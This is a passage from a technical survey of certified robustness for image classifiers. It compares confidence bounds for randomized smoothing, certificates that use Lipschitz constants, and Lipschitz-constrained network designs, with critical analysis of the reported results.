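The radius formula holds for any base model, but it gives a useful result only if the model classifies noisy images well. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on noisy images. At each training step, Salman and colleagues searched for the change to the image that most lowers the correct class's smoothed score, estimated from up to eight noisy copies. They then trained the base model on noisy copies of the changed image. This raised the certified share of ImageNet images from 49% to 56% for changes of length up to 0.5, and from 19% to 28% for changes of length up to 2. They kept the 2019 certification procedure, so the whole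 gain came from a base model whose predictions were more consistent under noise.

According to Delattre and colleagues, later methods leave a conventional classifier unchanged and use a diffusion model to remove noise from images before they are classified. They report a further significant improvement in certified accuracy on ImageNet from a procedure that replaces Hoeffding's inequality with a bound that uses the observed variance.

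## Estimating the smoothed output: Lipschitz, range and variance bounds compared, 2009 to 2026

Hoeffding's shift does not shrink when the scores vary little, so a bound that uses the observed variance can be much tighter, provided it allows for rare outputs that the sample may have missed.

### The empirical Bernstein inequality

Maurer and Pontil (2009), in *Empirical Bernstein Bounds and Sample Variance Penalization*, start from the case where the variance is known. Let the outputs lie between 0 and 1, and let A be the average of n of them. Bennett's inequality says that, with probability at least 1 − α,

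g(x) ≥ A − √(2C ln(1/α)/n) − ln(1/α)/(3n).

The proof uses the Chernoff step again. Let Y = f(x + e) − g(x), which is never more than 1. Because (e^u − 1 − u)/u² increases with u, every λ > 0 satisfies exp(λY) ≤ 1 + λY + Y²(e^λ − 1 − λ). Taking expectations gives

log E exp(λY) ≤ C(e^λ − 1 − λ).

For small λ the right side is close to Cλ²/2, the value for a Gaussian with variance C. For larger λ it grows exponentially, which allows for rare outputs far above the mean. This growth produces the extra term ln(1/α)/(3n), which shrinks faster than the square-root term as n increases.

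The defender sees only the sample variance V, so Maurer and Pontil also need a bound on how far V can fall below C. They consider what happens to nV when one output changes. A single change can lower nV by at most 1, and the squares of the n largest possible drops add up to at most nV·n/(n − 1). The sample variance is therefore sensitive to individual outputs only when it is large. From this they deduce that V falls short of C by more than r with probability at most exp(−(n − 1)r²/(2C)). Solving for √C gives, with probability at least 1 − α,

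√C ≤ √V + √(2 ln(1/α)/(n − 1)).

The last step gives each of the two inequalities a risk of α/2 and combines them. The result is the empirical Bernstein inequality,

g(x) ≥ A − √(2V ln(2/α)/n) − 7 ln(2/α)/(3(n − 1)).

The factor 7/3 in the last term is the sum of 1/3 from Bennett's inequality and 2 from estimating the variance. Maurer and Pontil credit Audibert and colleagues with a similar result that has a slightly worse constant.

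At α = 0.001 the last term of the empirical Bernstein bound is about 17.7/n. If all n outputs equal 1, they could be votes with a true share of α^(1/n), or about 1 − 6.9/n, which would be unanimous with probability α. Without further knowledge of the base model, no valid lower limit computed from the outputs alone can exceed that share, so the term must be at least about 6.9/n. The empirical Bernstein term is 2.6 times this minimum. With 100,000 copies that all score 1, the bound certifies a radius of 3.57σ, compared with 3.81σ for the Clopper–Pearson interval and 2.52σ for Hoeffding's inequality.

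The term also prevents the error in the earlier example of the concave score 1 − max(z − 3, 0), where 1,000 outputs equal to 1 gave a false lower limit of 1. If we cut the score off at zero so that its range is known, the empirical Bernstein inequality gives a lower limit of 0.982 for the same outputs, below the true smoothed output of 0.9996.

With fewer than about 90 copies at this risk, the last term of the empirical Bernstein inequality alone exceeds Hoeffding's shift, so empirical Bernstein gives a worse bound even if the outputs do not vary at all. With 10,000 copies, it gives a better bound whenever the sample standard deviation is below 0.43. The largest possible value is about 0.5, so Hoeffding's bound is then better only when the outputs vary almost as much as they can.

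### Three shifts compared

Lecuyer and colleagues had only mentioned the empirical Bernstein inequality as an option for smoothing, and Delattre and colleagues later built a certification procedure on it. They also considered the Gaussian concentration inequality but rejected it, because computing L is NP-hard and because L can far overstate the variance that the defender observes. NP-hardness alone does not rule the inequality out, since any upper bound on L gives a valid limit. But the upper bounds that are easy to compute are usually loose, so they overstate the variance even more.

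The table compares the bounds in an example with 10,000 noisy copies, α = 0.001 and σ = 0.4. The winning class's score has Lipschitz constant L = 5, and over the copies it has an average of 0.99 and a sample standard deviation of 0.05. For each bound, the table gives the shift, the two-class radius σΦ⁻¹(p) at the resulting lower limit p, and the number of copies needed for a shift of 0.0037.

| Bound | Shift | Certified radius | Copies for a shift of 0.0037 |
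|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian concentration, Lσ = 2 | 0.074 | 0.55 | 4 million |
| Hoeffding, range 0 to 1 | 0.0186 | 0.76 | 250,000 |
| Empirical Bernstein | 0.0037 | 0.88 | 10,000 |

Without sampling error, the radius would be 0.93. The variance and the 1/n term each contribute about half of the empirical Bernstein shift, so a smaller variance would not help much more at this n.

The Gaussian and Hoeffding shifts have the same form, with sub-Gaussian constants Lσ and ½ respectively. The Gaussian shift is smaller only if Lσ < ½, or L < 1.25 at σ = 0.4. For a steeper score with a known range, the Lipschitz constant does not improve the estimate of the sampling error.

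The ranking changes when the score is very smooth and the sample is small. Suppose L = 0.5 and σ = 0.25, so Lσ = 0.125, and the scores of 100 copies have a standard deviation of 0.1. At the same risk, the Gaussian shift is 0.046, Hoeffding's is 0.19 and the empirical Bernstein shift is 0.22, most of which comes from its 1/n term. Using the variance gains little because the standard deviation is already 80% of Lσ, and the empirical Bernstein shift becomes the smallest only after about 56,000 copies. If the standard deviation were more than about 95% of Lσ, the empirical Bernstein shift would never be the smallest at this risk, because it uses ln(2/α) where the Gaussian shift uses ln(1/α).

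A defender with a reliable bound on L can compare the Gaussian and Hoeffding shifts before sampling and use the smaller one without splitting the risk. Choosing between the Gaussian and empirical Bernstein limits after seeing the outputs requires splitting the risk between them, but this increases the shift only slightly. In the example with 100 copies, halving the risk raises the Gaussian shift from 0.046 to 0.049.

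### Soft scores instead of votes

Delattre and colleagues call their procedure Lipschitz-variance-margin randomized smoothing (LVM-RS). They designed it to choose scores with low variance that still separate the winning class from the others.

A classifier computes an unrestricted number for each class, and a score map turns these numbers into nonnegative scores that add up to 1. Hardmax gives the highest class a score of 1 and the rest 0, which is a vote. Softmax makes the scores proportional to the exponentials of the numbers. Sparsemax picks the valid scores closest to the numbers in Euclidean distance, which often sets many classes to exactly zero. Dividing the numbers by a temperature before applying softmax or sparsemax makes the scores more like a vote if the temperature is low and more nearly equal if it is high.

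Replacing scores with votes can add variance. Delattre and colleagues give the example of a score distributed symmetrically around ½, whose variance rises to ¼ however small it was before. Voting can also change which class wins. Suppose a model gives class A a score of 0.95 on 45% of the noisy copies, and gives A 0.45 and B 0.55 on the rest. B wins the vote, but A has an average score of 0.675, enough for a radius of 0.45σ before sampling error. But if the model gives A a score of 0.6 on every copy, the vote is unanimous while the average score supports a radius of only 0.25σ.

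For each input, LVM-RS tries the three maps at 50 temperatures between 0.01 and 50 on a first set of noisy copies. It picks the map and temperature that give the largest radius after subtracting the empirical Bernstein shift. It then computes the certificate by applying them to a second, independent set of copies. It uses separate samples for the same reason as when guessing the winning class.

The certificate at x applies only to the smoothed classifier that uses the map chosen at x, and Delattre and colleagues state that this classifier depends on the input. If an adversary changes the input to x + δ, the procedure may select a different map, whose prediction the certificate at x does not cover. Fixing one map and temperature for all inputs in advance would remove this problem but might reduce the gain.

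The main experiments use the base model that Carlini and colleagues introduced in 2023, in which a diffusion model removes noise from the image before a vision transformer classifies it. The baseline uses votes and the Clopper–Pearson interval. For each radius, the table gives the highest percentage of images certified as correctly classified across σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1. The risk is 0.001 throughout, with 100,000 noisy copies per image for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet.

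| Dataset and radius | Votes (Carlini and colleagues) | LVM-RS |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 0 | 86.7 | 88.5 |
| CIFAR-10, 0.5 | 58.3 | 60.2 |
| CIFAR-10, 1 | 29.9 | 32.4 |
| ImageNet, 0 | 79.9 | 80.7 |
| ImageNet, 1 | 51.6 | 53.9 |
| ImageNet, 2 | 25.5 | 27.4 |
| ImageNet, 3 | 14.0 | 14.3 |

LVM-RS raises certified accuracy over the baseline by one to three percentage points at most radii, with almost no extra computation. The gain is larger when the noise level is fixed at a high value. On CIFAR-10 with σ = 1, LVM-RS certifies 43.2% of images at radius 0.5, compared with 33.1% for the baseline.

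The ImageNet result at radius 3 cannot come from the procedure as described. With 10,000 copies and a risk of 0.001, the empirical Bernstein shift is at least 0.0018, so even a score of 1 on every copy certifies a radius of only 2.92σ, which is below 3 because σ was at most 1. The experiment may have used the Clopper–Pearson interval whenever hardmax was the best map.

The rest of the gain is also hard to attribute. According to Voráček's *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness* (2024), the Clopper–Pearson interval is the shortest possible deterministic interval for votes, so replacing it with the empirical Bernstein inequality on the same votes could only have made the certificates worse. The improvement must come either from the soft scores, which the inequality makes usable without Hoeffding's large shift, or from how the runner-up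 is handled. LVM-RS bounds the runner-up's score separately instead of using one minus the winner's lower limit, and this helps most at high noise levels, where the gains are larger.

The ablation study does not settle this. One part compares Hoeffding's inequality with the empirical Bernstein inequality on 1,000 ImageNet images. Another compares the score maps on a single image, all with the empirical Bernstein inequality. There, softmax and sparsemax at the right temperature certify a larger radius than votes. Neither part includes votes with the Clopper–Pearson interval, the baseline that LVM-RS has to beat.

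### Splitting the risk over classes

Bounding the runner-up separately requires dividing the total risk α among the limits. The safe choice is the Bonferroni correction, which divides it equally and relies on the union bound. With 1,000 classes and α = 0.001, each limit has a risk of one in a million.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, reduce the number of limits by grouping classes. They classify 100 noisy copies, give the winner and the runner-up their own groups, and put all other classes in one large group. While the large group has more votes than the runner-up, they move its most frequent class into a separate group. They then count votes on 10,000 fresh copies and compute a lower limit for the winner's share and an upper limit for every other group's share. Each limit is allowed to fail with probability α divided by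 the number of groups. A group's upper limit also holds for every class inside it, since no class can have a larger share than its group.

For example, suppose the winner has 45% of the votes, the runner-up has 30% and the rest are spread over many classes. At σ = 0.5 the exact radius is 0.100. With 10,000 copies, three groups are enough to certify a radius of about 0.078, while limits for all 1,000 classes certify about 0.069 and the usual procedure abstains.

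On ImageNet, the method typically needed three to five groups. At high noise levels, it did about as well as computing a separate limit for every class. At low noise levels, it did about as well as the usual procedure, which is better than separate limits there because it needs only one limit.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues also criticise Voráček for giving the winner and the runner-up a risk of α/2 each, but this split is sound if the defender guesses the winner on a separate sample. Their counterexample is a multinomial distribution for which limits set this way all hold at once with probability below 1 − α. A certificate needs only the winner's lower limit and the largest upper limit among the other classes to hold. Let B be the other class with the highest true share. The largest upper limit is at least as high as B's, so it can be too low only if B's own limit fails. The defender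 doesn't know B, but B does not depend on the new votes, so its limit fails with probability at most α/2. The winner's lower limit also fails with probability at most α/2, so the total risk is at most α for any number of classes.

In the example, this division certifies about 0.079, slightly more than using three groups does. The argument fails if the defender picks the winner from the same votes that set the limits, because any class might then win by chance.

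As printed, LVM-RS gives each class's confidence limit the full risk α and picks the winner from the certification sample, so it does not guarantee the stated risk of 0.001. Picking the winner from the first sample and halving the risk of each limit would fix this, and would raise the shift in the three-way comparison only slightly, from 0.0037 to 0.0040.

### Better limits and early stopping

For votes, the Clopper–Pearson interval is still wrong less often than the defender's accepted risk α allows. With n copies there are only n + 1 possible counts, so there are only n + 1 possible lower limits, the largest of which is α^(1/n). If the true share is higher than that, the limit is never wrong. With 100 copies and α = 0.001, this happens for every share above about 0.93.

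Voráček removes the slack with an extra random number W, drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. If k copies vote for the class, the lower limit is the smallest p for which

P(more than k votes) + W·P(exactly k votes) > α,

where n votes have a true share of p. This limit is wrong with probability exactly α, and Voráček proves that no other valid interval rules out false values more often. In practice the gain is small. With 100,000 unanimous votes and W = ½, the radius rises from 3.81σ to 3.84σ. The defender also has to accept the first W, because drawing again until the radius looks good would destroy the guarantee.

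The number of copies drawn matters more. If the winning class has a true share of 0.3, comparing that share with one half cannot certify it. A few hundred copies would be enough to see this, but the standard procedure draws all 100,000. A defender who instead checks an ordinary confidence limit repeatedly and stops when the result is convenient has many chances to be wrong, so the total risk of error can exceed α.

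A confidence sequence solves this problem by giving limits that hold at all sample sizes simultaneously with probability at least 1 − α. Voráček's simplest construction updates the limits only when the number of copies is a power of two. At 2^k copies it uses a risk of α/(k(k + 1)), and these risks add up to α over all k ≥ 1. Between updates, the old limits remain valid. With α = 0.001 and a true share of 0.3, Hoeffding's shift at 256 copies is 0.15, so the upper limit is usually below one half by then and the defender can stop. If sampling continues to 131,072 copies, the shift is about 35% larger than with a fixed sample size. Voráček proves that this growth has the smallest possible order, because the shift must exceed the fixed-sample one by a factor that depends on ln ln n.

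Betting gives another way to build confidence sequences. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020) developed this method in *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* for any outputs between 0 and 1, so it also applies to soft scores. For each candidate value m of the smoothed output g(x), an imaginary gambler starts with a capital of 1 and bets that the next output will be above m. A bet of size λ multiplies the capital by 1 + λ(output − m). The gambler may use earlier outputs to choose λ, but keeps it at or below 1/m so that the capital never becomes negative.

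If g(x) = m, the game is fair and the expected capital stays at 1. Ville's inequality, which extends Markov's inequality to a whole sequence, then bounds the probability that the capital ever reaches 1/α by α. The defender can therefore rule out every m for which the gambler's capital has reached 1/α, and the lower limit is the smallest m that remains.

Suppose every output is 1. A gambler who always bets the maximum, 1/m, multiplies the capital by 1/m each time and has m^(−n) after n outputs. The capital reaches 1/α for every m up to α^(1/n), so the lower limit is the same as Clopper–Pearson's, without the 17.7/n penalty. But a single output of zero would have wiped out the capital, so practical methods bet less and adjust λ to the variance of the outputs so far.

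Betting also helps in the three-way comparison. Suppose the score is 0.74 on about 4% of the copies and 1 on the rest, which gives the mean of 0.99 and standard deviation of 0.05 used there. The best constant bet gives a shift of about 0.0020, roughly half the empirical Bernstein shift, and a radius of 0.90 instead of 0.88. The defender must choose the bet before seeing the outputs, but could use the first sample to find a good one.

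*Li, Li, and Dai's Contribution to the Discussion* (2023) responded to this work with intervals based on the bootstrap, which draws new samples from the observed outputs. Such intervals are unsuitable for certificates because they, too, can ignore rare values. If all the observed outputs are equal, every new sample repeats that value and the interval has zero width.

Voráček adapted the betting approach to votes, where it gives limits close to Clopper–Pearson's. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026) timed this version against standard smoothing in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, using σ = 0.5 and base models trained on noisy images. The time per image fell from 9.8 to 1.2 seconds on CIFAR-10 and from 123.5 to 24.9 seconds on ImageNet. The guarantee for each input remains the same, and the share of images certified at radius 0.5 hardly changed, going from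 41.4% to 40.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 45.4% to 45.6% on ImageNet.

### Certificates from about one model run

Several methods published in 2026 go further and avoid most of the noisy model runs. They all weaken the guarantee.

Lin and colleagues replace the noisy copies with a calculation. They approximate the network by a linear function near the input, which makes its outputs under noise approximately Gaussian. They then approximate the resulting class scores by a Dirichlet distribution, a distribution over shares that add up to 1. Sampling from it takes little compute. They draw 100,000 samples, count how often the predicted class has the largest share, and apply the Clopper–Pearson interval to the count.

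The interval is valid for the Dirichlet distribution but not necessarily for the votes of the actual network. Lin and colleagues bound the distance between the approximate and true distributions of scores, but the bound contains an unspecified constant, applies only when the variance is small, and is not used to compute the certified radius. If the approximation is poor, a method of this kind can certify radii that do not hold for the actual network.

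Lin and colleagues report that, for CIFAR-10 networks trained without noise, 85.4% of test images are correctly classified and certified with a positive radius at σ = 0.5. When they counted the votes of such a network on 100,000 noisy copies, only 8.4% of the images qualified. Both figures require the correct class to win more than half of the votes under the same noise. If the two base models are the same, as the description of the training implies, most of the certificates are false for the smoothed classifier. The higher certified accuracy they report is therefore not evidence of greater robustness.

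*RRISE* trains a second network to predict the vote shares from the clean input. It compares the predictions with Clopper–Pearson lower limits on separate calibration inputs, then subtracts a fixed amount from every later prediction, chosen so that the result is a valid lower limit for most inputs. On CIFAR-10, this certified 70.3% of images as correct with a positive radius, compared with 70.9% when using 10,000 noisy copies per image. After about 50,000 to 100,000 inputs, the method has saved more computation than its training used.

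The probability in this guarantee is over inputs as well as noise, so some inputs may get a false certificate every time. The main comparison permitted a risk of 0.25 for both this method and the standard one, which is 250 times the usual value. The guarantee also assumes that new inputs come from the same distribution as the calibration inputs. An adversary's inputs do not, and a small change to an input might fool the second network. A certificate computed at a clean input can still be correct for the smoothed classifier around that input, but the guarantee does not cover a certificate computed at an input that has already been attacked.

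Zargarbashi and colleagues address this problem with a method called ProxC. It approves a prediction using a test that needs only one noisy copy of the input, such as whether the model's highest score exceeds a threshold. They set the threshold on a calibration set of clean inputs so that false approvals are rare. They apply the half-space bound from the exact smoothing certificate to the false-approval rate, averaged over inputs and noise. To keep this rate below 5% under any attack of length 0.14 at σ = 0.5, the rate on clean inputs with noise must be at most Φ(Φ⁻¹(0.05) − 0.28), or about 2.7%. Only the original clean input has to come from the calibration distribution, so the adversary may change it in any way within the radius.

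On ImageNet, ProxC approved 56.1% of the inputs, compared with 70.1% for standard smoothing with 2,000 model runs. ProxC needed one run for the certificate and 50 more to determine the predicted class. But a false-approval rate of 5% of all inputs could amount to 9% of the approved ones. That rate is also an average, so an adversary who can choose which inputs to attack could concentrate on those where the one-run test fails.

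A second version of ProxC runs the full sampling procedure whenever the quick test rejects an input. It certified 72.4% of the inputs with 829 model runs on average. Its guarantee still holds only on average over inputs, because it does not recheck inputs that pass the quick test.

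## Certificates that use the base model's Lipschitz constant, 2023 to 2026

The certificates from 2018 to 2020 use only the range of the outputs, while the bound L‖δ‖ uses only the base model's Lipschitz constant L. A defender who knows both the range and L can take the smaller of the two bounds, but a bound that uses both facts at once can be smaller still, because no base model is the worst case for both. The worst case for L‖δ‖ is a linear function, which eventually leaves any fixed range, and the worst case for the range-based certificates is a sudden step, which has no finite Lipschitz constant.

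### A slope bound from the range and L together

Delattre and colleagues prove such a bound for a base model with Lipschitz constant L and outputs between 0 and r. At every x,

‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ L · erf(r/(2√2·Lσ)).

The error function erf(a) is the probability that a standard normal variable lies between −√2·a and √2·a. So the bound is L times the probability that a mean-zero Gaussian variable with standard deviation σ lies within r/(2L) of zero.

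The proof starts from Stein's lemma, by which the slope of g in a direction u of length 1 is E[f(x + e)(u·e)]/σ². It then pairs each noise vector e with its mirror image e′ = e − 2(u·e)u, which has the same component perpendicular to u and the opposite component along it. The mirror image has the same Gaussian distribution as e, but u·e′ = −u·e. Replacing e with e′ in Stein's lemma and averaging the two versions gives

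u·∇g(x) = E[(u·e)(f(x + e) − f(x + e′))]/(2σ²).

The points x + e and x + e′ are 2|u·e| apart, so the outputs there differ by at most 2L|u·e|. They also differ by at most r, because of the range. With v = u·e, which is Gaussian with standard deviation σ, this means

u·∇g(x) ≤ E[min(2Lv², r|v|)]/(2σ²).

The first term in the minimum is smaller when |v| is below r/(2L). Integrating each term over the region where it is smaller produces two boundary terms that cancel, leaving L·P(|v| ≤ r/(2L)).

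The bound is attained by a clipped linear function f that equals r/2 at x, rises with slope L in the direction u, and stays constant once it reaches 0 or r. Its outputs at any two mirror-image points differ by the smaller of the two limits. This example also explains the formula, because the sloping part of f is r/L wide and the slope of g at x is L times the share of noisy copies that land on that part.

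That share is at most 1, so the bound never exceeds L. The Gaussian density is at most 1/(σ√(2π)), so the share is also at most r/(Lσ√(2π)), and the bound never exceeds r/(σ√(2π)). For r = 1 this is the flat smoothing bound of 0.4/σ.

The two bounds are equal when Lσ = r/√(2π), or about 0.4r. There, the combined bound is 0.79 times either one, so the certified radius is 26% to 27% larger. The gain soon disappears when Lσ is larger or smaller, as these values for r = 1 show.

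| Lσ | Increase in radius over the better separate bound |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1% |
| 0.3 | 11% |
| 0.4 | 26% |
| 0.5 | 17% |
| 1 | 4% |
| 2 | 1% |

At σ = 0.5, for example, the gain is worthwhile only if L is between about 0.5 and 2. In the best case, where Lσ is about 0.4, the Gaussian shift for the sampling error is also 20% smaller than Hoeffding's.

For a classifier with several scores, L may be the Lipschitz constant of the whole score vector. If the scores are nonnegative and sum to r, any two score vectors are at most √2·r apart. The same proof then gives a slope of at most L·erf(r/(2Lσ)), and the best noise level becomes r/(L√π).

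### The test on a 5-Lipschitz network

The theorem needs scores that change gradually, so it can't use votes, which jump from 0 to 1. Delattre and colleagues generalise sparsemax to produce scores that add up to any chosen total r without increasing the network's Lipschitz constant. A larger r allows larger margins but also raises the slope bound.

They tested the theorem on a CIFAR-10 network whose design guarantees L = 5. They trained it on images with noise of standard deviation 0.4, set r = 3, and smoothed the network at the best noise level for these values, 0.34. Each smoothed certificate used 10,000 noisy copies and a risk of α = 0.001. The table gives the percentage of images certified as correctly classified.

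| Certificate | Radius 0.14 | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lipschitz constant only | 40.0 | 33.6 | 27.2 | 13.7 | 9.2 |
| Smoothing only | 47.9 | 32.0 | 28.2 | 6.4 | 0.0 |
| Both | 52.6 | 46.2 | 39.1 | 21.9 | 13.5 |

The combined certificate is the best at every radius, but the theorem cannot explain all of the improvement. As Delattre and colleagues describe the test, the combined and smoothing-only certificates differ only in their slope bound, which is 3.95 for the combined certificate and 5 for smoothing alone. The lower bound makes every certified radius 1.27 times as large. The combined certificate should therefore certify the same share of images at radius 0.25 as smoothing alone does at 0.197. That share can be at most 32.0%, because smoothing alone certifies 32.0% at the smaller radius of 0.19. The reported share is 39.1%, so the two runs must have differed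 in some other way too.

The smoothed certificates took 0.9 seconds per image, while the Lipschitz certificate took 0.004 seconds because it needs only one run of the network. Because of the computation that sampling requires, Delattre and colleagues warn against concluding from the table that the random procedure is inherently better.

### Adding L to the Φ⁻¹ certificate

The erf bound allows the same slope at every output level. The Φ⁻¹ certificate uses the value of g(x), so it does better when the vote is nearly unanimous, but it does not use L. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues combined the two for scores between 0 and 1.

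The worst case given g(x) = p is again a ramp, but no longer centred on x. Let s be the position along u, measured from x, and let h(s) rise from 0 to 1 with slope L, starting at s₀ and ending at s₀ + 1/L. Choose s₀ so that the average of h over the noise is p. The theorem's slope bound is L times the probability that the noise lands on this ramp:

‖∇g(x)‖ ≤ L[Φ((s₀ + 1/L)/σ) − Φ(s₀/σ)].

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues prove this with Pontryagin's maximum principle, a tool from optimal control. A shorter proof follows the argument that gave the half-space in the original certificate. Averaging f over the noise in all directions perpendicular to u leaves a function k(s) with the same range and a Lipschitz constant of at most L. Since h is 0 before the ramp and 1 after it, h ≤ k before the ramp and h ≥ k after it. On the ramp, h rises at least as fast as k. So some point c has h ≤ k to its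 left and h ≥ k to its right, which means (h − k)(s − c) ≥ 0 everywhere. As before, taking the expectation over the noise gives E[k(s)s] ≤ E[h(s)s]. By Stein's lemma, no base model that meets the conditions has a steeper g at x than the ramp does.

For two classes, the certified radius is −s₀ − 1/(2L), the distance over which the ramp's average over the noise falls from p to one half. As the ramp slides past x, this average falls at the maximum rate the slope bound allows, so g cannot fall from p to one half over a shorter distance. For L = 4, σ = 0.12 and p = 0.9, the radius is 0.180. The certificate that does not use L gives 0.154, which is 15% smaller.

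Delattre, Caillon and colleagues instead compute the radius from the slope of Φ⁻¹(g), which they derive from the slope of g. They divide Φ⁻¹(p) by the largest value of this slope within a distance ρ of x. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with LiResNet, a network designed to have a small Lipschitz constant, smoothed with σ = 0.12. Including L brought the certified accuracy closer to the accuracy under a standard gradient-based attack. They present this as a partial explanation of why smoothed models' accuracy under attack exceeds their certified accuracy. They describe the certified accuracies as approximations.

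One approximation was to set ρ = 0, which uses only the slope at x. In the two-class example, the resulting radius is still valid. The slope of Φ⁻¹(g) falls from 0.87/σ at x, where p = 0.9, to 0.85/σ where p is one half, so using the slope at x gives a radius of 0.177, slightly below the valid radius of 0.180.

The other approximation was to estimate L by a search instead of using a proven upper bound. If the estimate is too low, the certificate can be false. The accuracy under attack is probably too high, because the attack did not target the smoothed classifier directly.

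### Finding L for an existing network

A network built from linear layers and ReLUs is linear on each of a huge number of regions, one for each combination of active and inactive units that can occur. Its Lipschitz constant L is the slope on the steepest region. In their tutorial slides *Robust Certificates for Neural Networks*, Delattre and Cao (2025) credit Virmaux and Scaman with the 2018 result that computing L exactly is NP-hard. No known algorithm computes it efficiently for every network.

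Multiplying the layers' Lipschitz constants gives the upper bound that takes the least compute. For a linear layer, the constant is the largest singular value of its weight matrix, which is the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a vector. A residual block adds its input to the output of a small subnetwork, so its constant is at most the subnetwork's constant plus 1.

Delattre, Caillon and colleagues compared this product with the steepest slope that a gradient search found within 0.15 of an input. They tested LiResNet and ResNet-110, a standard image network with 110 layers.

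| Network | Noise in training | Steepest slope found | Product of layer constants |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-110 | 0 | 235 | 2.3 × 10¹⁰ |
| ResNet-110 | 0.25 | 25 | 3.2 × 10¹² |
| ResNet-110 | 0.5 | 19 | 9.7 × 10⁹ |
| ResNet-110 | 1 | 3.8 | 1.3 × 10¹¹ |
| LiResNet | 0 | 22 | 37 |
| LiResNet | 0.5 | 4.8 | 6 |

With L = 10¹⁰, the erf bound is still valid, but at ordinary noise levels it agrees with the flat smoothing bound to more than 15 decimal places. Training ResNet-110 with noise made it much smoother near the inputs, but the product did not shrink by a similar amount.

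The product is so large because it describes the worst case, in which each layer maps the direction it stretches most onto the direction the next layer stretches most. This rarely happens in practice. Delattre, Caillon and colleagues built a random network of 110 linear layers, for which the true constant is easy to compute. The product was about 260,000, while the true constant was close to zero.

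The search results are much smaller, but they are lower bounds on L. For any two inputs, the change in output divided by the distance between them is at most L. A search returns the largest such ratio, or the steepest slope, that it found, and it may have missed a larger one. If the true constant is twice the estimate, a radius of margin/(√2·L) computed from the estimate is twice the radius that the true constant guarantees.

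The search also covers too small a region. Even the exact steepest slope within 0.15 of x would not be enough for the theorems about g, because their proofs compare outputs at noisy copies of x. At σ = 0.12, almost all noisy copies of a CIFAR-10 image lie about 6.7 away from it.

For ordinary networks, a perfect estimate of L might not help much either. If L were really 19 for the ResNet-110 trained with noise of 0.5, smoothing at the same noise level would give Lσ = 9.5, and the erf bound would increase the radius by only 0.05%. The theorems are useful for smoother networks such as LiResNet. With p = 0.9, σ = 0.12 and the product bound L = 6, the radius is 8% larger than without L. Using the search estimate of 4.8 would raise the gain to 12%, but the radius would not be guaranteed.

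Even the figure of 6 is uncertain, because Delattre, Caillon and colleagues computed the singular values by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a vector by the weight matrix and its transpose until the vector's direction settles. Brau and colleagues point out that this method approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early gives a constant that is too small and a radius that is too large. Gram iteration avoids this by approaching the value from above.

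Some methods use local estimates of the Lipschitz constant L and accept a weaker guarantee. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes one that tries to reject attacked inputs instead of classifying them correctly. If an attack changes the prediction by moving a clean input at most ε, the attacked input lies within ε of the decision boundary, so its margin is at most a multiple of Lε. If L is a valid global bound, rejecting every input with a margin at or below that level catches every such attack.

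For ordinary networks, they call the computable global bounds vacuous and use local estimates. They acknowledge that an estimate can be too low and break the guarantee without warning. On a standard CIFAR-10 network, their detectors rejected every attack tried within the stated radius, but the estimate of L was large enough to certify only 62% to 82% of these rejections. Taking the largest of several estimates raised this share by up to 34.8 percentage points, but the detectors also rejected more clean inputs.

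### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

The alternative is to design the network so that L is known from the start. If every layer has a constant of at most 1, so does the whole network. Most designs make the weight matrices orthogonal or nearly so. An orthogonal matrix preserves the length of every vector, so the product bound is nearly tight. Brau and colleagues group the methods by where they impose this constraint.

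The first group adds a penalty to the training loss proportional to the squared norm of WᵀW − I, which is zero when the weight matrix W is orthogonal. Training makes W only approximately orthogonal, so the Lipschitz constant L is not strictly guaranteed.

The second and largest group trains an unrestricted matrix θ and converts it into a valid W. One such conversion is W = exp(θ − θᵀ), which is orthogonal for every θ. Ordinary training methods work unchanged, but each training step has to compute the conversion and its gradient for every layer.

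The third group changes the optimiser so that W stays orthogonal. Each update multiplies W by an orthogonal matrix close to the identity. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reduced the computation enough to train networks with one to two billion parameters. Because the updates are small, it replaces the matrix exponential with the first few terms of its series and corrects the accumulated error at the end of each epoch.

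They also need a substitute for convolutions, which combine neighbouring pixels. They prove that a single-channel convolution that wraps the image around at its edges preserves all distances only if it just shifts the image and possibly changes its sign. Their network therefore shifts some channels by one position and mixes the channels with orthogonal matrices.

A small L is not enough for a useful certificate, because the margins may be small too. Brau and colleagues compare two networks on one CIFAR-10 image. An ordinary ResNet-56 has a margin of 10.2, but an attack reduces it to zero within a distance of about 0.07. A network with L = 1 certifies a radius of 0.24 for the same image. To get large enough margins, designers use training losses that penalise any margin below √2·Lε, where ε is the radius they want to certify.

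On CIFAR-10, LipNeXt classifies 85.0% of clean images correctly and certifies 73.2% at radius 0.14 and 43.3% at radius 0.42. A larger version, trained with additional images from a diffusion model, reaches 92.7%, 81.7% and 55.8% on the same measures. The gains from more data may shrink, since Brau and colleagues cite a finding that certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 grows only with the logarithm of the number of training images.

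Smoothing still certifies more images at larger radii. On CIFAR-10, LVM-RS certified 60.2% of images at radius 0.5, more than the larger LipNeXt certifies at radius 0.42, although LipNeXt is more accurate on clean images. The gap is wider on ImageNet. LipNeXt certifies 41.2% of images at radius 0.14. A version trained for radius 1 certifies 22.4% at that radius, eight points more than the previous best network of this kind, while LVM-RS certified 53.9% at the same radius. The comparison favours smoothing in one respect, since LVM-RS uses a diffusion model and a vision transformer as its base model. But LVM-RS has to sample, whereas LipNeXt runs once per image and its certificate has no sampling risk.

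That certificate depends on correct arithmetic. Brau and colleagues describe a formal check of the software for an earlier kind of Lipschitz network, which found errors that an adversary could exploit. In one demonstration, the software certified 98.42% of a set of handwritten digits at a radius within which attacks succeeded. LipNeXt trains with low-precision numbers, so rounding errors at any stage could make its Lipschitz constant differ from 1.

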